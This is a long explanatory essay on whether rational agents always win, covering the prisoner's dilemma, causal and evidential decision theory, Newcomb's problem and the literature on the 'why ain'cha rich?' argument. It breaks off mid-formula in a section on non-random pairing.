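# Can rational agents always win? Outcomes, the prisoner's dilemma and the search for a decision procedure that guarantees success

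## What it means to win, to be rational and to follow a decision procedure

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain aims and beliefs ought to choose. Its usual standard is instrumental rationality, which means choosing the means that best serve one's own ends, whatever those ends are. In Peterson's example from *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, it is rational to take an umbrella if you aim to stay dry and it is raining hard. If rationality is just skill in serving your own ends, it seems that a rational agent should never do worse, judged by its own aims, than an irrational agent in the same position.

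A simple game challenges that idea. Two people who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Maximisers choose whichever act has the best expected consequences for their own ends, and two of them playing together get 1 each. Rule-bound cooperators follow a rule to cooperate, without working out whether it benefits them this time, and two of them get 3 each. The maximisers get a third as much even though they made no mistake in their reasoning.

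### The prisoner's dilemma

The game is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. The prisoner's dilemma got its name from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker. According to Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Tucker was on leave at Stanford, with an office in the psychology department, when a psychologist there asked him to give a seminar. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and promises each one freedom for confessing (defecting) while the other stays silent (cooperating).

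The argument for defecting is that it gives you a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. One option dominates another when it does better however the rest of the world turns out, so defection dominates cooperation. The other player has the same payoffs and the same argument, so both defect.

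Defecting still pays more on average when you assign a probability to the other player's move, provided that probability is the same whichever act you choose. If the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting pays 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average and cooperating pays 3p. Defecting therefore pays 1 + p more, which is always at least 1.

The players cannot escape the dilemma by signing a contract, because the game does not allow enforceable agreements. Harsanyi, speaking in the same seminar, credited Nash with separating games that allow such agreements from games that do not. Making the players kinder would not help either, because the payoffs already reflect everything a player cares about, including any concern for the other person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may each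 meet less success than if they had not pursued them rationally. The entry adds that the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs, and nothing about how the other thinks.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can earn more by changing only their own strategy. He proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, if players may choose their moves at random with set probabilities. In the table, a player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0. The other outcomes are not equilibria, because either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

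An equilibrium can still be worse for both players than another outcome. Nash included a game with the same structure among his examples, in which both players get 1 if they both make one move and −1 at the equilibrium, but he did not dwell on it. Flood and Dresher thought their game counted against treating equilibria as the natural solutions of games. But *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* starts with a preliminary observation that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The two maximisers above would therefore still get only 1 each if they had better information about each other's moves.

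### Expected utility, causal and evidential

Most choices have no dominant option, so the standard tool is expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes (numbers for how much the agent values them), each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent does the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it has rivals built to handle infinite values, goods that resist comparison, vague probabilities and aversion to risk. Peterson gives the example of heart transplants. On his simplified figures, a patient can expect about 11 more years of life with the operation and 1.5 without it. A patient who cares only about expected years should therefore have it, even though 7.1% of patients die an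 average of 18 days afterwards.

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the phrase "its probability if the agent does the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the dispute with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and who therefore does not study. His argument has the same form as the dominance argument above, but it is plainly bad because studying changes the chance of passing. Everyone in the debate accepts that dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states of the world are independent of the act. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they disagree about whether that independence has to be probabilistic or causal.

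Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires probabilistic independence. An evidential agent weighs each outcome by its probability conditional on the act, so it chooses the act that would be the best news:

V(A) = sum over states S of P(S given A) × u(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) requires causal independence. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent considers each hypothesis K about how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does. It weighs these hypotheses by their plain probabilities, which do not shift with the act:

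U(A) = sum over hypotheses K of P(K) × u(A and K)

For the student the two sums agree, because studying is both good news about the exam and a cause of passing it. They differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose a gene causes both a disease and a taste for a certain herb. The herb is harmless and gives 1 unit of pleasure, while the disease has a value of −100. The disease affects 80% of people who eat the herb and 20% of those who don't. An evidential agent who takes these figures as its own conditional probabilities scores eating at 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining at −20, so it abstains. A causal agent reasons that it either has the gene or lacks it, and that eating the herb does not change its chance p of getting the disease. Eating then scores 1 − 100p and abstaining scores −100p. The causal agent eats, because eating scores 1 more whatever p is.

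Most people side with the causal agent about the herb. Opinion is far more divided when the correlation exists because someone has predicted the choice, or because a second player thinks just as the first does.

### Good decisions and good results

A lottery ticket costs $2 and carries one chance in ten million of a $10 million prize. The expected prize is $1, so a buyer loses $1 on average. For someone who cares only about money, and about each dollar equally, buying the ticket is a mistake, even if the ticket wins. Conversely, accepting a bet that wins $100 with probability 9/10 and loses $10 with probability 1/10 is worth $89 on average, but one time in ten a person who refuses it ends the day richer than a person who accepts.

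Peterson calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and rational if the chooser did what there was most reason to do at the time. His example of a right but irrational decision is King Carl of Sweden's attack on the Russian army at the battle of Narva in 1700. Carl had little to gain, and the Russian army was about ten times the size of his own, but a blizzard blinded the Russians and the Swedes won in under two hours.

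The economist Richard Zeckhauser, in Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022), holds that a good decision raises the chance of a good outcome without ensuring it, and that people who keep deciding well get better outcomes over many decisions. This claim is about averages over repeated choices, and it assumes that the rewards on offer are not set according to how people decide. That assumption fails in most of the hard cases in this subject.

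People can easily state the distinction but find it hard to apply. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to judge a decision to operate on a heart patient. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The researchers varied only who made the decision and whether the operation succeeded. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated a physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The effect was smaller but still clear among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Success is weak evidence of how well someone chose, but people are strongly tempted to treat it as strong evidence.

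### Three readings of "rational agents win"

If the slogan means that rational agents get the best actual result, it sets a standard that no one can meet and that is therefore no use for comparing procedures. In a lottery, for example, nobody without foreknowledge can follow a procedure that always picks the winning ticket.

Winning could instead mean that no available act had a higher expectation than the one the rational agent took. Anyone who maximises expected utility wins in this sense almost by definition, even if they are unlucky. The two maximisers in the dilemma also count as winners with 1 each, since neither could have expected more by cooperating. But this definition inherits the dispute about probabilities, because the causal agent and the evidential agent in the herb case each took the act with the highest expectation by their own calculation. Defenders of CDT can argue that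 their calculation is the one that matters. The Stanford entry on causal decision theory cites a 2022 result by Bacon that only following CDT maximises the expectation of actual value.

On the most demanding reading that still allows for luck, rational agents win if no other rule predictably leaves its followers better off. A lottery winner is not a counterexample, because the rule "buy lottery tickets" predictably leaves its followers poorer. The prisoner's dilemma is a real objection, because when maximisers are paired with maximisers and rule-bound cooperators with each other, anyone who knows the payoff table can predict that the cooperators will be richer. This result depends on the pairing, since a cooperator who meets a maximiser gets 0.

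Much of the argument about winning comes from switching between the last two of these readings. Each cooperator who received 3 could have received 5 by defecting against the same partner, so the rule did well even though each act under it was worse than the best one available. Comparing acts means holding the other player's move fixed, while comparing rules means letting that move change with the rule. The cases below test all three readings, and most of them are difficult because someone predicts, observes or responds to what the chooser does.

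### What a consistent procedure would have to do

A decision procedure is a rule that takes a description of a choice and the chooser's beliefs, and returns the permitted options. "Cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas" is too narrow to be a full procedure, because it doesn't cover other choices, such as those about umbrellas or heart transplants. People who ask for a single consistent procedure may mean any of three things.

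People looking for a decision procedure may want one rule that covers every problem. This demand is easy to meet, because anyone can add exceptions to a rule as awkward cases turn up. "Maximise expected utility, except in prisoner's dilemmas, where you cooperate" covers every problem. The demand excludes such rules only if it also requires a rule to reach all its verdicts for the same reason.

Or they may want a procedure whose later choices carry out its earlier plans. Suppose the two suspects meet the night before their arrest and sincerely agree to stay silent. The next morning, in the cells, a maximiser who trusts the other suspect compares 5 with 3 and confesses, abandoning the plan even though the payoffs and the maximiser's aims haven't changed. A more far-sighted maximiser would have foreseen this and planned to confess from the start. That agent carries out its plan but earns 1,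 so consistency between plans and choices doesn't guarantee a good plan.

Or they may want a procedure that still works when everyone uses it. This can mean that nobody gains by being the only one to abandon the procedure, which is Nash's condition. Kuhn drew attention to a passage near the end of Nash's thesis where Nash asks what a "rational" prediction of rational play would be. If the players know the prediction, it should be one that none of them wants to deviate from. But "works" can also mean that everyone does well, and no pair of moves in this game meets both conditions. If everyone defects, nobody gains by switching alone, but everyone gets only 1. If everyone cooperates, everyone gets 3, but any single player would gain by defecting.

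### How the slogan changed

The phrase "Rational agents should WIN" comes from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with a perfect record has left a closed box beside an open one holding $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the chooser would take it alone, and otherwise nothing. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking both boxes, and people who take both leave with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky rejected this reply. He proposed comparing rules by their results, starting from the people who leave with the most money and working out from them what counts as reasonable.

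Many readers took the phrase as a promise of success. In April 2009 Yudkowsky conceded that it had been misunderstood and tried a replacement, "rationality is systematized winning". He also narrowed the claim, saying that people should reconsider what they call rational if a supposedly irrational agent beats them systematically and predictably. The main objection in the discussion was that agents maximise expected success, while actual success also depends on how favourable the world is and how good their information was. Others answered that an agent who wanted only a high expectation could get one by ignoring bad news. The agent wants the result, and the expectation is its best guide to getting it. Both points seem correct. The objection rules out reading the phrase as a claim about actual results, but it doesn't affect the comparison of rules, because a predictable loss is already a loss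 in expectation for whoever predicts it.

According to a later critique, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, the slogan arose to correct people who prized rituals of logic even when these got in the way of their goals, and it tends to lose its qualifier and become "rationality is winning" as people repeat it. In December 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that more technical wording would have been wiser. He suggested that how much you are currently winning is a sanity check on how rational you can claim to have been, and that if you catch yourself saying the winning strategy is not the most rational one, you should check both your reasoning and what you mean by your words.

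This is much weaker than the 2008 position. A predictable loss is now a reason to look for a mistake, and the search might not find one. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem say they have looked and found none.

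## Newcomb's problem: whether richer choosers chose better

Newcomb's problem doesn't require a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers, who take only the closed box, and about 90% of two-boxers, who take both boxes. The chooser knows this. Yesterday, the predictor put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the chooser to one-box. The other box is clear and holds $10,000 instead of the usual $1,000, which doesn't affect anyone's argument.

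| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the closed box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

The second row is better than the first in both columns, just as defecting is better than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma whatever the other player does. Here, the prediction takes the place of the other player's move.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, remarking that almost everyone finds the answer obvious but people split about evenly over what it is. Wolpert and Benford recall in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* that Newcomb himself would have taken just the closed box, because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

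### What each choice pays on average

With a 90% reliable predictor, the averages are:

One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Two-boxing: 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $1,010,000 = $110,000

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses these sums, so it recommends one-boxing. The predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability r, one-boxing averages $1,000,000r and two-boxing averages $1,010,000 − $1,000,000r, so one-boxing has the higher average whenever r is above 50.5%.

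Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the fact that the million is already either in the box or absent. Let p be the chooser's probability that it is there. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing $1,000,000p + $10,000. Two-boxing is worth $10,000 more whatever p is, so the predictor's reliability doesn't affect the comparison.

Wolpert and Benford argue that the two calculations describe two different games. In one game, the predictor's accuracy fixes how likely each prediction is given each choice, and the chooser controls only the choice. In the other, chooser and predictor act independently, so the choice carries no information about the prediction. No game can fit both descriptions, and Wolpert and Benford think the puzzle arises because the story leaves open which one applies.

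The two descriptions do conflict, but the second doesn't quite fit the philosophers who take both boxes. If choice and prediction were independent, the predictor would be equally likely to expect one-boxing from one-boxers and two-boxers, so it couldn't be right about 90% of each group. Causal theorists accept the 90% figure and the correlation it implies, but they deny that a correlation should affect a decision when the decision can't influence the thing it is correlated with.

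### The argument from riches

One-boxers turn the averages into a taunt: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Spelled out, the argument is:

1. People who one-box end up with $900,000 on average.
2. People who two-box end up with $110,000 on average.
3. Anyone facing the problem can work this out before choosing.
4. It is irrational to take an option if people who take it predictably end up much poorer than people who take the other option in the same problem.
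5. So two-boxing is irrational, and CDT, which recommends it, is wrong.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps. Two-boxers also can't blame their results on bad luck. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe points out that she could have won both prizes. Erica answers that as the number of plays grows, the chance that Chloe's average winnings will be far from their expected value shrinks towards zero, so her bad luck was predictable.

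That leaves the fourth step, and most of the literature is about three words in it, "the same problem".

### The causal reply

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, drew a different moral from the story: if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, quotes them with approval and adds that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose.

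Suppose that 900 of 1,000 one-boxers face a full box and 100 an empty one, while for 1,000 two-boxers the numbers are reversed. Among people with a full box, each two-boxer leaves with $10,000 more than each one-boxer, and the same is true among people with an empty box. Two-boxers still do far worse overall, because nine in ten of them had an empty box in front of them before they chose.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) reproduces a retelling by the philosopher James Joyce that makes the causal side more intuitive. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He explains that last Friday he paid $1 million into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing the bill now clearly won't change your bank balance.

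Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, compares the taunt to advising people to fly first class because everyone in first class is rich. One-boxers can agree that this is bad advice. A traveller learns nothing about her wealth from buying a ticket if she already knows roughly how much money she has, and Schwarz grants that no existing decision theory, including EDT, recommends that she buy the first-class ticket.

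He also imagines a dinner at which known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu while known supporters of EDT choose between rotten meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but nobody would count that in favour of CDT. However, the host rewards people for their theory, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards an expected act, whatever reasoning leads to it. Greene uses this difference to argue against the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality as such. The predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, and would reward it just as much if one-boxing were rational. A causal theorist can accept this and still reply that one-boxers and two-boxers had different options, whatever the reason for the difference.

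Another objection to the causal reply comes from the philosophy of free will. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts for his own reasons, but a hidden device would make him do the same thing if he wavered. Many philosophers say that this person had no opportunity to do otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who says so can't also excuse two-boxers on the ground that they had no opportunity to get rich. This limits who can use the causal reply, but it doesn't affect two-boxers who think the person in a Frankfurt case did have an opportunity to do otherwise.

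### A predictor who changes sides

The taunt would lose its force if one-boxers and two-boxers both had to admit that a skilled predictor can make rational people poor. Lewis looked for an argument that would make one-boxers admit this, but reported with regret that the obvious one fails.

Suppose the predictor announces that from now on it will leave the million only for people it expects to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. With $10,000 in the clear box, one-boxing is rational under EDT when the probability of getting the million is more than one percentage point higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

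- If EDT calls two-boxing irrational, the predictor rewards two-boxers. The million is then very likely given two-boxing and very unlikely given one-boxing, so EDT favours two-boxing after all.
- If EDT calls one-boxing irrational, the predictor rewards one-boxers, and EDT favours one-boxing after all.
- If EDT ranks the two equally, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Two-boxing is then better by $10,000, so they aren't equal.

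Every possible case leads to a contradiction, so no predictor could carry out this policy while convincing people that it was doing so. An evidential agent can never expect, when it chooses, that the choice it considers rational will leave it poorer, whereas a causal agent in Newcomb's problem does expect this. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently maintain that one-boxers' riches prove nothing and one-boxers that they prove a great deal.

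EDT's immunity to the taunt is less impressive than it sounds. Followers of EDT maximise their expected riches given the act, and the taunt is based on people's average riches given the act, so we should expect EDT to do well by that measure.

### Cases where evidential choosers end up poorer

The immunity holds only from the standpoint of someone about to choose. Over many rounds, an onlooker can sometimes predict that EDT's followers will do worse than others. For instance, if both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT and CDT both take the two boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves them only the small prize. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls people who leave the small prize behind even when they can see into both boxes "insane", and does not take their greater winnings as evidence that they are rational.

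His other example separates the two theories. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games, and a bettor must choose one of two bets on each game.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on the Yankees** | +$1 | −$2 |
| **Bet on the Red Sox** | −$1 | +$2 |

Just before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If an evidential bettor hears that she will win, she backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If she hears that she will lose, she backs the Red Sox again, because a losing bet on them loses $1 instead of $2. The Red Sox win only 10% of the games, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1). A causal bettor reasons that her bet can't affect the game, so she still gives the Yankees a 90% chance of winning. She backs them every time and gains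 an average of 70 cents a game.

For the example to work, Arntzenius has to assume that the causal bettor has no opinion about which bet he will place. Otherwise, a bettor who knows he is about to back the Yankees and hears that he will lose should conclude that the Red Sox are going to win. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the story is subtly incoherent and that it averages returns over the wrong population of acts.

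Arif Ahmed developed the second objection in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. As Schwarz describes it, a result counts as foreseeable only if people can foresee it from the evidence they have when they choose. Gallow's Erica, who holds the same view, says that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. A bettor who has heard "you will win" and one who has heard "you will lose" have different evidence, so comparing their winnings is a mistake.

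Among bettors who heard that they would win, Red Sox backers gain $2 and Yankees backers gain $1. Among those who heard that they would lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. Evidential bettors, who back the Red Sox, do better in both groups but worse overall, because nine times out of ten they are in the losing group.

This is the causal theorists' defence of two-boxing, with announcements in place of full and empty boxes. Ahmed accepts the defence here but rejects it in Newcomb's problem, because the bettor knows what she heard, while nobody has seen inside the closed box. Schwarz asks why the chooser's information should determine which people we compare. He would compare people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. Ahmed objects that two-boxers can't justify this without assuming their own theory. Schwarz agrees,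 but says that Ahmed can't justify his own way of grouping people either.

### The demand for equal opportunities

In 2019 the philosopher Ian Wells tried to compare how followers of EDT and CDT fare when given equal opportunities. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe his case as a complicated series of decisions, predictions and coin tosses that guarantees the EDT follower will end up poorer. They object that the result depends on the two agents having different beliefs about what they themselves will do, so the agents don't really face the same decision problem. They refer readers to a 2020 reply by Ahmed for more.

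The objection may prove too much. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who know themselves well also have different beliefs, since the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. If such differences invalidate a comparison, the original taunt seems to fail too.

Isaacs and Levinstein devised a case with no outside predictor. Captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it landed tails. In each of two rounds John sees a light. The light is red nine times in ten if the coin landed tails, and one time in ten if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too, and the captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red.

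If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the light in front of him may be one he rigged earlier, which makes it weaker evidence of tails. In the most fully worked-out version, the chance of torture given that he pays is about 86.7%. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if he minds torture much more than losing a dollar. Yet the coin has already landed, and the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't.

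An evidentialist might answer by counting moments instead of people. If the prisoners are payers, a smaller share of the moments at which a prisoner sees red belongs to prisoners who face torture. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this is true only because payers create extra red lights, which lowers the share without changing what happens to them. This seems right, and of all these cases, theirs most weakens the idea that EDT is the theory for people who want to win.

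This doesn't show that two-boxing is right, though. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision rule everywhere that rule is computed, including inside a predictor. FDT recommends one-boxing because the prediction depends on the agent's rule. It also recommends keeping the dollar, since the coin does not depend on that rule.

### Wealth held and wealth created

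Gallow reduces the dispute over fair comparison to a pair of formulas. Let K stand for a way things might be that the chooser can't affect, which here means a full box or an empty one. Define

CER(A|B) = sum over K of P(K given B) × V(A in K)

where V(A in K) is the money that A brings if K holds. This is what option A would earn on average in the long run that someone who chooses B should expect to face. For Newcomb's problem with $10,000 in the clear box, it gives four figures.

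| | In a one-boxer's long run (box full 90% of the time) | In a two-boxer's long run (box full 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing earns** | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| **Two-boxing earns** | $910,000 | $110,000 |

Erica and Chloe use different tests:

- Erica: choosing A is irrational if CER(not-A|not-A) > CER(A|A).
- Chloe: choosing A is irrational if CER(not-A|A) > CER(A|A).

Erica compares each option's own long run, $900,000 for one-boxing and $110,000 for two-boxing, and concludes that two-boxing is irrational. Chloe keeps the long run fixed and changes only the option. She concludes that one-boxing is irrational, because two-boxing would have earned $910,000 in a one-boxer's long run. She finds nothing wrong with two-boxing, because one-boxing would have earned only $100,000 in a two-boxer's long run. Each passes her own test and fails the other's. With two options, Erica's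 test is the same as EDT, and Chloe's holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as causal theorists do, so neither test can settle the disagreement neutrally.

Chloe's test also has trouble with other games. Suppose a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects you not to open. Over many games, someone who always opens the black door earns an average of $20 per game, but would have earned $80 by opening the white door. The same holds with the colours swapped, so by Chloe's test both choices are irrational.

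Chloe tries to escape by judging strategies that mix the two doors. If you open each door half the time and the predictor can't foresee which one comes next, you average $50. But this predictor can foresee it, so the true average is still $20. Chloe then proposes to judge people as if they were unpredictable, and Erica answers with a game of two envelopes. One holds $20 for certain. The other holds $100 if the predictor, which is now 90% reliable, expected you to take the $20, and nothing otherwise. If Chloe treated herself as unpredictable, she would choose to take the risky envelope seven times in eight. She would average $11.25, while someone who always took the sure envelope would get $20, so she gives up the idea.

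What she ends up with is a measure of how much each choice squanders:

L(A) = CER(not-A|A) − CER(A|A)

Choosing A is irrational if L(A) is greater than L(not-A). One-boxing has a loss of $10,000, while two-boxing has a loss of −$10,000, which is a gain. Opening either of the two doors has a loss of $60, so neither choice is irrational. The measure is meant to judge people's rationality by the wealth they create by choosing, not the wealth they have afterwards. Being rich doesn't make an heir a shrewd investor. To judge his investing, we compare his fortune with what it would have been if he had invested differently. By that standard, the one-boxer is like an heir who inherits $1 million and then wastes $10,000 of it.

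Erica objects that she gave up the smaller sum to get the million. Chloe replies that if they played a thousand times, the predictor could make all thousand predictions before the first play, so nothing Erica did would cause any box to be full. Erica concedes that there is no causal link, but holds that leaving the smaller sum is evidence of the million, and that this is enough for her to take the credit. The conversation ends with neither persuaded.

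In the envelope case, taking the risky envelope brings $10 on average where the sure one would have brought $20, so it squanders $10. Taking the sure envelope brings $20 where the risky one would have brought $90, so it squanders $70. Chloe's final proposal therefore requires her to take the risky envelope and expect half as much money as Erica. Chloe accepts this and says that rational people can end up poor because of how the world is. Her position is consistent, but it preserves the link between rationality and riches mostly by changing what counts as riches. Someone who wants money has little reason to care how much of it she can take credit for. A causal theorist would answer that she should still care about what she can affect, because she can't decide about anything else.

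### Whether results can choose a theory

Both sides could agree that a comparison between two groups is fair only if their circumstances differ only in their choices and in whatever those choices made a difference to. But they would disagree about what counts as making a difference. If it means causing something, the choice made no difference to the closed box, and the one-boxers had an unfair start. If it means being evidence for something, the choice did make a difference, and the full boxes count in favor of one-boxing. Anyone who applies the principle has therefore already chosen between CDT and EDT. This supports Lewis's description of a standoff. Schwarz goes further, concluding that the taunt always begs the question in disputes between decision rules.

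*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) extends the point to standards of rationality in general. It responds to the claim that we can settle which decision theory is best by picking the one that gets the most utility. In Clifton and DiGiovanni's view, "winning" gives very little guidance until someone makes it precise, and each way of making it precise either permits too much or relies on some further principle.

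If winning means never following a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another, many ways of forming beliefs and making decisions qualify. If it means having done well in the past, we need a reason to expect that whatever produced the success will continue, and a track record alone can't provide one. Some methods provably approach the best possible performance, but the proofs assume endless chances to try again, and some mistakes are permanent. So we also need principles that we accept for reasons other than their results, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

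Some readers of the essay objected that they knew of nobody who thinks avoiding certain losses settles everything. That is a fair complaint about one of the essay's targets, but it doesn't answer the point about decision theories. Another reader defended winning as a guide to Newcomb's problem. A payoff table lists the two-boxer's $1,010,000 alongside the one-boxer's million without showing which tends to happen, and asking who wins draws attention to that difference. This explains well why one-boxing appeals to people, but a two-boxer can accept all of it and reply that the choice still doesn't affect what is in the box.

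Greene is more hopeful about results. He compares the decision theorist to a scientist testing drugs, who has to say which variable the experiment changes. If the variable is the act, the experimenter holds the contents of the boxes fixed, and two-boxing brings $10,000 more. If it is the decision theory a person follows, the experimenter gives different people different theories and lets an accurate predictor examine them all, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing end up richer. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so on this view a one-boxer can think in causal terms throughout and disagree with CDT only about what to test.

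Greene favours testing theories, because it would be odd if being rational made people do worse once differences in ability, information and luck were set aside. He calls theories that do well in such tests "success-first", and EDT isn't one of them. In cases like the herb, neither the act nor the theory behind it affects who falls ill. People who abstain miss the pleasure and gain nothing, so the test counts against any theory on which they should abstain.

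The programme has gaps, several of which Greene points out himself. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that rational people keep their resolutions, but this doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor after it has filled the box. Christopher Meacham proposed following the plan you would have chosen for yourself before you had any evidence. If plans are judged by their causal effects, the choice of plan depends on how likely you would have thought it that the prediction had not yet been made, and nobody knows how to put a number on that. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable test. Still, in *Rationality and Success* (2013), Greene had predicted that, given enough time and variety of circumstances, people would move towards norms that bring success, because other norms keep producing bad results.

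A causal theorist can accept every result of these experiments and still take both boxes. The experiments show which theory it pays to have, but someone standing in front of the boxes is choosing between boxes, not theories. Schwarz points out that everyone agrees you should turn yourself into a one-boxer if you know the problem is coming and can change how you make decisions before the predictor examines you. On the figures used here, a causal agent who cares only about money would pay up to $790,000 for the change. Once the prediction was made and the box closed, the same agent would pay up to $10,000 to undo the change.

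## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma between a maximiser and a rule-bound cooperator

Two strangers who play the prisoner's dilemma once, knowing nothing about each other, lack the connection between choice and riches that one-boxers can point to in Newcomb's problem. Maximisers defect and rule-bound cooperators cooperate. The players can be two maximisers, two cooperators or one of each.

| Pairing | Payoffs | Combined payoff |
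|---|---|---|
| Two maximisers | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Two rule-bound cooperators | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| One of each | 5 for the maximiser, 0 for the cooperator | 5 |

A player who gets 1 has done badly even if the other player also gets 1, because neither is trying to outscore the other. If winning did mean outscoring the other player, the maximiser would never lose and the cooperator would never win, but that would be a different game, in which 1–1 and 3–3 are equally good draws and nobody has reason to regret mutual defection.

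If winning means earning more points for yourself, which type does better overall depends on who meets whom.

### Random pairing

Take a large population in which a share x of people are cooperators and the rest are maximisers, and pair everyone at random. A cooperator gets 3 with probability x and otherwise nothing. A maximiser gets 5 with probability x and otherwise 1. On average they get:

Cooperator: 3x

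Maximiser: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's average | Maximiser's average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 (for a lone maximiser) | 3 |
| 75% | 2.25 | 4 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 2 | 1.69 |
| 0% | 0 (for a lone cooperator) | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the share x of cooperators in the population, maximisers average 1 + x more than cooperators, so a cooperator who becomes a maximiser gains 1 + x on average. Her partner loses 3 if he is a cooperator (from 3 to 0) and 4 if he is a maximiser (from 5 to 1), which averages 4 − x. Together they lose 3 − 2x on average, which is at least 1. The population's average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², therefore falls with every conversion.

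Early converts to maximising don't notice any harm, because a maximiser earns more than the 3 that everyone would get under full cooperation as long as more than half the population cooperates. Once fewer than half cooperate, even the maximisers earn less than 3, but any of them who went back to cooperating alone would lose at least 1 more.

Full cooperation is the best outcome for this population, but that isn't true of every prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is true of a symmetric game like this one if the payoff for mutual cooperation is at least the average of the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. Here mutual cooperation pays 3 and that average is 2.5, so the condition holds. If exploiting a cooperator paid 8 instead of 5, the population's average payoff would peak at 3.25, when three quarters of people cooperate. A group that could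 pick one rule for all its members would then do better with "cooperate three times in four" than with "always cooperate".

### When people mostly meet their own kind

Pairing need not be random. People may play mostly with relatives or neighbours who grew up with the same rule, even if nobody can tell what rule a given partner follows. (If players can recognise each other's type and choose partners accordingly, they have new options, and the game changes.) Suppose each person meets their own type with probability a, and with probability 1 − a meets someone at random. On average they then get:

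Cooperator: 3 × (a + (1 − a)x)
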